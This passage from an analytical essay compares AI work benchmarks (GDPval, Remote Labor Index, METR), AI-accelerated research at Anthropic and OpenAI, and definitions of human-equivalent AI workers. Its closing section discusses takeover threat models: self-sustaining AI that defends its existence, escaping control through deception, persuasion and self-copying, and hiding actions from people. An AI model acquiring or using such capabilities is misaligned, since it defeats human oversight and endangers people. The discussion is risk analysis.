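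Aguilera Briones tested his method on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It couldn't be decided under economic definitions, because outperforming someone on cognitive tasks isn't evidence that an AI can replace them at work. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has repeated this independently. But his point about evidence applies to every definition based on occupations. To show that an AI can do 60 of 100 occupations, someone has to give it the work that people in those occupations are paid to do.

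## Two tests on paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two groups tested AI systems on paid work in 2025, and their best results differed by a factor of 19. In OpenAI's test, *GDPval*, professionals rated the best model's work at least as good as an expert's in 47.6% of comparisons (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects, and the best AI finished only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

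Used as conversion factors, these rates would turn one million copies into 476,000 workers or 25,000.

### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each supply more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

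Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and one finished product, such as a spreadsheet, report or set of slides. The average task takes an expert seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote.

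The published results cover 220 of the tasks. Graders from the same occupation ranked the AI's work against the expert's without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Human level on this scale is slightly above 50%, because two equally good experts would beat each other equally often and sometimes tie. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore close to expert level on these tasks.

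### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues bought most of their projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who had already done the work for clients. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, and half took less than 11.5 hours. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

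One project asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, and the whole job took the freelancer 60 hours. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments.

Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, a commercial AI agent, had the best rate when the benchmark launched, passing 6 of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

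### Scores since launch

| Date | GDPval, best rate of wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, best automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Mid-2026 | | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| October 2026 | | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The October figure comes from the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. GPT-6 Astra is second on that leaderboard at 20.83%, and the two models' scores differ by one project.

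GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham. An AI exactly as good as the experts would score 57% with that many ties, so graders already preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to that of experienced professionals. *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's results for its September 2026 flagship on several tests of professional work, but not on GDPval.

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with a rating of 1866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't measure how often an AI matches a person.

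### When one part fails

GDPval applies an average rule. It combines results from separate tasks, and strengths can also make up for weaknesses within a task, because a grader may prefer a clear, well-designed report despite a small error. The Remote Labor Index applies a minimum rule within each project and then averages across projects. Excellent animations of the earbuds don't make up for an unusable 3D model, but an AI that fails every video project can still earn credit for audio projects.

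Requiring every part to work can greatly lower a score. Suppose each project has five essential parts, and an AI has a 47.6% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the whole project is 0.476⁵, or 2.4%, almost exactly the launch result.

That match is a coincidence. By February 2026 the best scores were 74% and 4.2%, and the same calculation would need between ten and eleven parts per project to connect them, even though the projects hadn't changed. The calculation also underestimates how often an AI completes a whole project successfully, because an AI's errors tend to occur together. A model that misreads the brief, for example, may get every part wrong.

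The failures at launch give more direct evidence. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems found in roughly 400 evaluations, with some deliverables in more than one group:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Each deliverable received at least one label, so the 54% without a "poor quality" label failed only because something was missing, broken or inconsistent. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next. These cases fit the explanation that one bad part makes the whole project fail. But nearly half of the deliverables contained poor work, and supplying a single missing file wouldn't have made those acceptable.

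GDPval's failures look milder, and better prompting can prevent some of them. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, including by looking at its files as images. With this prompt, it looked at its files as images in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

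Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both a pass rate and a score for the same model on the same work, which makes the effect of the scoring rule easier to see. On its 122 professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1%, as one would expect if the score gives credit for partly finished tasks. The score is 1.7 times the pass rate, while the best GDPval result in February 2026 was 18 times the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, so the scoring rule probably explains only part of the gap between those two tests.

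### Other causes of the gap

GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and usually produce text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index leans towards 3D models, video, design and audio, because its evaluators must be able to inspect the results in a web browser. For the same reason, it leaves out back-end programming, which produces little that a client can look at. AI systems were generally weaker at images and sound than at text. Many agents couldn't view or listen to their own work to check it, and Mazeika and colleagues link this to the gaps that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5's abilities. The few successes at launch included sound effects, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

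Brand and Burnham report that the first Remote Labor Index runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software installed. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the agents used, so they used weaker substitutes. For the mid-2026 tests, described in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional programs and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 in the original set-up described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must therefore come from better conditions rather than better models, but the Center for AI Safety hasn't separated the two effects.

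GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The higher figure is weak evidence of greater reliability, because agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The two groups also answered different questions. GDPval's graders ranked the AI's work against an expert's, so the AI lost if its work was even slightly worse. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators judged whether a client would accept the work. A client might accept slightly worse work that satisfied the brief, so the Remote Labor Index may be more lenient on this point.

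The hardest part of grading is catching work that only looks finished. One project asks for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D model to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%.

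The average Remote Labor Index project takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval task. Brand and Burnham mention this as one reason for the low scores, but later results from the Center for AI Safety count against it. When the Center grouped the projects by how long they took a person, the models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

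### The pass mark inside a task

Task length matters much more in the measurements of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

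On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound because the tasks are too short to measure anything longer.

Raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the horizon by a factor of 11 for Opus 4.5 and at least 5 for Mythos Preview. Whether an AI "can do" five-hour tasks depends on the pass mark, and with a stricter one the same AI can do only half-hour tasks. A 50% mark is reasonable when failures are easy to spot, as when software fails its tests, but it would be a poor standard for tax returns, where mistakes are harder to spot.

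METR's time horizon also fails to predict results on freelance work. Extending its curve for Opus 4.5 to 11.5 hours, the median length of a Remote Labor Index project, gives a success rate of about 38%, but Opus 4.5 completed only 3.75% of the projects. The prediction already accounts for length, so the kind of work, the tools and the client's standard must matter more in explaining the tenfold difference. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety decided not to report time horizons for the index.

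### Rising tides and crashing waves

Averages across tasks and results for whole projects can also give different impressions of how AI improves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at only a narrow set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves gradually at most tasks at once.

Mertens and colleagues drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI work from people experienced in those jobs. They found gradual improvement across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps on particular ones. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97%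 on most text-based tasks by 2030.

The standard for passing in these rates is low: work need only be of "minimally sufficient quality". The study also includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it leaves out the missing skills that bring a score based on the weakest skill down to zero. Success rates could therefore rise on these tasks without any progress on the rest of a job.

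Even where AI improves evenly at individual tasks, its success rate on whole projects can rise sharply. The next table shows this for a project of ten tasks that must all succeed, again assuming independent errors.

| Success on each task | Success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 88% | 28% |
| 97% | 74% |

The first ten-point improvement raises the rate for whole projects by barely two points, and the next 18-point improvement raises it by 25. A client who buys only finished projects would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump. The Remote Labor Index has risen this way, from 4.2% in February 2026 to 21.25% in October, though the better tools also contributed.

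### One million copies

| Result used as a conversion factor | One million copies count as |
|---|---|
| GDPval at launch, 47.6% | 476,000 workers |
| GDPval in February 2026, 74% | 740,000 workers |
| Remote Labor Index at launch, 2.5% | 25,000 workers |
| Remote Labor Index in October 2026, 21.25% | 212,500 workers |

None of these counts is right, because a success rate, like the ability scores, doesn't measure how much work gets done in a day.

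The conversion factor can be well above 1 despite a low success rate if copies work fast enough, there are enough suitable projects and someone can pick out the good results. Suppose a copy spends the full 24 hours allowed in the mid-2026 tests on every project and succeeds at 21.25% of them. Since success hardly depends on project length, the projects it completes will average about 28.9 hours of human work. On average, it will do 6.1 hours of human work a day, or 77% of an eight-hour working day, so a million copies would do the work of about 770,000 people. If each attempt took one hour, they would do the work of 18 million.

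People have to pick them out. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each Remote Labor Index project, and they could compare it with the freelancer's finished work, which a real client wouldn't have. If a million copies each made one attempt an hour, 190,000 people would be checking their work at any moment. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take 570,000 people. On GDPval, checking takes about an hour. If an expert checks each of GPT-5.2 Pro's products and redoes the 26% judged worse than a human expert's, a seven-hour task takes 2.8 hours of the expert's time on average. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse arrangements of this kind, in which the AI makes an expert more productive rather than replacing one.

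Failed attempts also cost money. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a budget of up to $50 per project and an automation rate of 8.3%. If it spent the whole budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $600, the same as the average freelancer's price. For Fable 5, with a $150 budget and a 15.8% rate, the cost would be about $950. These figures are upper limits, because many runs used less than the full budget, and an operator who knew which projects to avoid would pay far less. But the cost of failed attempts affects whether Karnofsky's copies could pay for themselves. METR has begun to measure such costs directly with an "expenditure horizon", which *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes as the cost at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than people working on the same problem.

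The choice of tasks is harder to correct for than speed or cost. GDPval gives the AI everything it needs to know in the request, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. An occupation could also qualify for GDPval even if 40% of its tasks weren't digital, so a 74% success rate on the digital tasks might cover only 44% of the job. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that involves dealing with a client or a team. Karnofsky's standard requires an AI to do anything a remote worker can do, including this excluded work, so an AI could score 100% on both tests and still count as zero workers.

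One alternative is to test an AI on the regular work of a single organisation. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and required the models to gather their own context. One of its researchers had earlier tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. This score again uses an average rule, and a report that earns two-thirds of its marks may still need a person to finish it.

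## Definitions tied to one job: the AI researcher

A definition can also require only that an AI do one job, even if it would fail at others, such as law or piano teaching. This makes a count of human-equivalent workers easier to test, because an employer knows how many people do the job, records what they produce and can see what changes when AI takes over part of it.

The best-developed definitions of this kind are about the people who build AI. AI companies use their own models for this work and have begun to publish figures about it. The job also matters in Karnofsky's argument, where the copies research how to run more copies.

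### The superhuman coder

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI progress speeds up sharply once a company has a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI that meets three conditions. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers. The copies do the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. The AI can also do coding tasks in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise.

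For a company with 1,000 research engineers, the definition works out as follows:

1,000 engineers × 30 = 30,000 copies

30,000 copies × 30 times the speed = 900,000 workers

Each of these workers is equal to the company's best engineer, but only at coding. The company gets 900 of them for each engineer it employs. Each copy of the AI completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so a million copies would count as 30 million engineers. This speed is based on how long tasks take, not how fast the model writes, so it already accounts for failed attempts and needs no separate conversion factor for skill.

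The words "on average" allow some jaggedness, meaning that a copy can be much faster at some tasks than at others. Suppose a copy did half of the coding work 59 times as fast as the best engineer and the other half at the engineer's speed. Its average speed would be 30 times the engineer's, but a whole project would still take just over half the usual time. A million copies would then finish about as many projects as two million engineers, not 30 million. To rule this out, the average has to be calculated from the total time taken on a normal mix of tasks.

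The definition also doesn't require skill at deciding what to investigate and which experiments to run first, though Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at this as the median researcher at a leading company. In an example of how their model works, a superhuman coder makes AI progress 8.5 times as fast, and they don't expect research to go 900 times faster.

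One of their two forecasting methods starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems with automatic scoring. They chose a target score that would beat about 95% of human attempts, but expected that the first AI to reach it would still fall short of a superhuman coder, because it might not cope with very large codebases, vague instructions or several connected projects at once. In the last step they name, an AI that can do all this at human cost and speed becomes 30 times faster and cheaper, so a copy goes from being worth about one engineer to being worth 30. They estimated that this step would take six or seven months at the 2024 rate of progress.

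### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now also forecasts an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A more exact version requires a project with AI and no human coders to go as fast as the same project with human coders and no AI, with the AI allowed to use 5% of the project's computing power.

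This definition sets a value for the AI workforce as a whole but not for each copy. In a company with 1,000 coders, the copies together count as at least 1,000 workers, compared with 900,000 for the superhuman coder. If it took 30,000 copies to match the 1,000 coders, each copy would count as a thirtieth of a worker, and a million copies would count as about 33,000 workers. The copies can be slow at some coding tasks because there are many of them, but if they all lack a skill the software requires, they fail the test because the project stops.

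No company is likely to dismiss its engineers to find out, so in practice the test depends on managers' guesses. It also depends on who counts as a coder, since many AI researchers write their own code. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI "collaborates", which Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes as doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

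According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Claude leads 26% of the work, but people still supervise all of that share, so the labour saved depends on how long supervision takes. As an invented example, suppose that people spend a tenth of the usual time on the work Claude leads, half the usual time on another 64% where it collaborates, and the full time on the remaining 10%. They would need about 45% of the original hours, so each person could do 2.2 times as much. If supervising the 26% took no time at all, the figure would rise only to 2.4. Even a large increase in AI-led work can therefore have a modest effect while people remain closely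 involved in the rest.

The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a different milestone, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

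The 3.1 figure measures running time, so it is closer to a raw copy count than a worker count. An agent might do a day's work in an hour or spend a day on a dead end. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, "not how many researchers those agents can replace".

Each company evaluates itself using its own definitions, so their results aren't comparable. If an agent finishes a six-hour task after one correction from a researcher, OpenAI counts it as a success with an intervention, while Anthropic might rate it as "collaborates" or "leads". Anthropic bases its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risk. OpenAI also uses an AI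 system to judge whether its agents succeeded.

### Thirty thousand agents and a doubling of speed

Neither measure shows how much faster the companies' models are improving. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

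Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the 0.9 increase in speed, AI accounts for a rise from 1 to about 1.72.

Other measures of AI's effect at Anthropic give much larger numbers.

| Measure | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer, July to September 2026 | More than 45 times | 2024 |
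| Staff's own estimates of their productivity | About 12 times | Working without AI |
| Speed of improvement in benchmark scores | 1.9 times | Before October 2025 |
| Speed of improvement, counting only AI's contribution | About 1.72 times | Before October 2025 |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. More code isn't necessarily more progress. The staff estimates come mainly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

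The baselines differ too. Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI before October 2025, so 1.72 understates the effect compared with having no AI. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because Jurkovic guessed in *Timelines Forecast* that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's figure is somewhat higher than Anthropic's own earlier ones because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

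Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

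The number of agents per person depends on how many researchers and engineers Anthropic has. If it had 1,000, the 30,000 agents would amount to 30 for each of them, and if it had 3,000, there would be 10. Both staff numbers are illustrative.

But many of them may be idle. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If that were true of all 30,000, only 6,000 would be working at any moment. Over 24 hours, those 6,000 would work as many hours as 18,000 people working eight-hour days, which is still 6 to 18 times the illustrative human staff.

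### Why the gap doesn't isolate a missing skill

The minimum rule may explain why such a large number of agents only roughly doubles the speed of progress. Research needs both engineering and judgment about what to try. If the agents can do plenty of engineering but have little judgment, progress depends on how quickly people can supply it. Anthropic describes the remaining gap this way, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, which reports that Claude carries out well-specified experiments very fast but is much weaker at choosing which problems are worth solving.

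The same gap could appear even if every agent were as good as a human researcher at everything, because experiments need chips. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because computing power would limit it. If the same relationship held at higher productivity, the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. (Raising 1.5 to a power of a little over six gives 12, and raising 1.15 to the same power gives about 2.4.) If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, and the other half doesn't speed up, AI progress as a whole would be about 1.7 times as fast.

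This matches the estimate of AI's contribution almost exactly, without assuming that AI lacks any skill. The match is probably luck, since the calculation extends a rough guess far beyond its intended range and relies on a weak poll. But it shows that scarce computing power could explain the whole gap.

There is some evidence that computing power is scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI says its researchers made up for about 85% of the fall by running other models on the hardware. They evidently had other experiments waiting. METR didn't find any bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion. Even if METR is right, computing power could still limit how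 much each extra agent adds.

Human review can become a bottleneck when people have to check the agents' work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This is partly due to missing skill, because reliable agents would need less checking. But companies also review code written by their best engineers, and they have security reasons to supervise agents however capable they are. The time agents spend waiting doesn't distinguish review needed because they lack skill from review that would happen anyway.

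Task length has a similar effect. If agents do only pieces of work that take a few hours, a person still has to divide up the project, combine the results and decide what comes next, even if the agents do every piece well.

Adding researchers also has diminishing returns, because teams duplicate one another's work and some experiments can't start until others finish. If Anthropic hired 30,000 excellent human researchers tomorrow and bought no more chips, nobody would expect its progress to speed up 10 or 30 times.

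A cleaner test would give two similar research groups the same chips and managers, then add human researchers to one and agents to the other. If both groups sped up equally, the agents' skills wouldn't be the problem. Companies could also test the effect of improving the agents' judgment without running more of them. The published figures don't include either comparison.

The conversion factor from agents to researchers depends heavily on assumptions. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, a speed-up of 1.72 would mean the 30,000 agents did the work of 0.72 extra researchers for each person on the staff. If researchers were instead 12 times as productive, the agents would do the work of 11 extra researchers for each person. The table applies both assumptions to one million copies.

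| Basis for the conversion factor | With a staff of 1,000 | With a staff of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed-up, in proportion to researchers | 24,000 workers | 72,000 workers |
| Staff's own productivity estimates | 367,000 workers | 1,100,000 workers |

For a given staff size, the two methods differ by a factor of 15. The first probably undercounts because it ignores diminishing returns and scarce chips. The second probably overcounts because it relies on the Slack polls and treats each person's gain as a gain for the whole company. Both describe agents working under human direction, so neither shows what a million copies could do without it.

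### Two unpublished research questions

Giving agents a whole research project is a more direct way to look for a missing skill. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

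The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use per project, rented chips and internet access. They did all the engineering without human help, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The organisers intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

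The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours and settled for weak negative results. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

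The main problem seems to be lack of skill rather than slowness, because both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. More copies or more time would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults. This looks more like a skill near zero than one at 0.2 of human speed. But the skill isn't fixed at zero, because turning on the model's extended reasoning after the trial runs improved the work.

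Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This time the model found a real dataset to work with, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and repeated most of the other failures. This makes it less likely that the weakness was specific to one model or set of tools.

Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, since an agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. The study also had no human comparison under the same conditions, and the original papers had taken months. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Some of the study's organisers disclose that they already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The organisers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities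 in AI research.

The two cases are better evidence of how the agents failed than of how often such failures happen. In both projects, the logs show the agents continuing to do competent engineering long after a good researcher would have changed course. The co-authors disagree about whether to call the missing skill creativity, judgment or something else, so it would be hard to list it as a single skill in a skill profile.

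It's also unclear how much AI development needs this skill. Kirgis and colleagues point out that much of that development may consist of improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If an AI researcher is someone who can take an open question to a publishable answer, a million copies of the agents in this study would probably count as zero researchers. They could still do the work of a great many research engineers for people who knew what to ask them.

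## Definitions tied to the tasks a takeover would require

An AI that fails as a researcher could still be dangerous, because a takeover wouldn't require every skill that remote work does. Anyone counting human-equivalent AI workers to judge that danger should start from a list of the skills a takeover would require.

Most writing about AI risk once imagined a superintelligence, which by assumption has every ability a takeover requires. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, asked instead about an AI with those abilities "and only those". He calls them crucial capabilities and thinks many different combinations could be enough, including some nobody has thought of.

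The list also depends on the outcome. Sotala distinguishes an advantage large enough for world domination from one large enough only for a catastrophe, which he defines as at least ten million deaths. An AI with a slim chance of taking over might also act if it expected a rival AI to act first and reduce that chance further. It could then do great damage without the skills to take over.

### Dangerous types that could arrive before AGI

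Hendrycks and colleagues define several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Five of them are:

| Type | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Create new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| Recursive AI | Do all of AI research and development without people, producing much more advanced AI |
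| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

Each definition is pass-or-fail, and the score for ten cognitive abilities doesn't directly measure whether an AI meets any of them. An AI could fall short of AGI on that score and still meet the definition of a cyberwarfare AI.

An AI able to cause a pandemic or conduct cyberwarfare could do enormous harm, perhaps with people directing it, even if it couldn't take control of anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a narrow ability can have serious consequences when the AI has a powerful interface or influences a critical decision, and that several moderate abilities may be enough in combination. It also warns that an AI that does well on a reasoning test may not plan or use tools reliably. One alarming test score is therefore weak evidence that an AI could carry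 out a whole plan.

### Why a test of the worst skill can come too late

The lag that Coey warns of in worst-case tests can last for years if a system is very jagged. Suppose a system's scores range from 0.1 to 10 times human level, and every score doubles each year. The weakest skill reaches human level after about 3.3 years, when the strongest is at 100 times human level. A takeover plan that needed only skills that started at 0.5 or higher would become feasible after one year, about 2.3 years before the system passed the worst-case test.

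The delay would be shorter if developers concentrated on the weakest skills. If a takeover plan needed the AI's worst skill, there would be no delay, because the plan would become possible only when the AI passed the test. Coey's argument therefore depends on takeover plans not needing whatever AI does worst.

He also thinks society's institutions can handle the ways people differ from one another but may not be able to handle AI's unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses. His example is an AI that is good at explaining dangerous weapons and bad at judging why someone is asking about them.

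In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives reasons to think that AI's abilities will stay uneven. Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is sceptical of the "drop-in remote worker". This is an AI that could do everything a remote employee does without any change to the workplace, and it is close to Karnofsky's definition.

Developers can train AI intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check a business strategy that way. AI also does better when someone can paste everything relevant into its context window. This is easy with a codebase but much harder with the job of a colleague of Toner's, who manages the centre's finances and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Toner's other two sources of unevenness are physical work and opponents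 who try to make the AI fail.

Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things, and says uneven AI could still be disruptive and risky. Newer models may have overcome the failures she describes, but her four causes don't depend on any one model. If she is right, a count of drop-in workers could stay at zero for years while AI gains dangerous abilities one at a time. But two of her four causes suggest that AI's lasting weaknesses could be in skills a takeover needs, because a takeover would face determined opponents and might require physical work.

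### The case for a longer list

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI systems would need several advanced capabilities to escape human control, though experts disagree about which combination they would need and at what level. The capabilities it describes include deception, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of themselves in varied circumstances.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied the more extreme case of human extinction with two colleagues. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he lists four things an AI would need:

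- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

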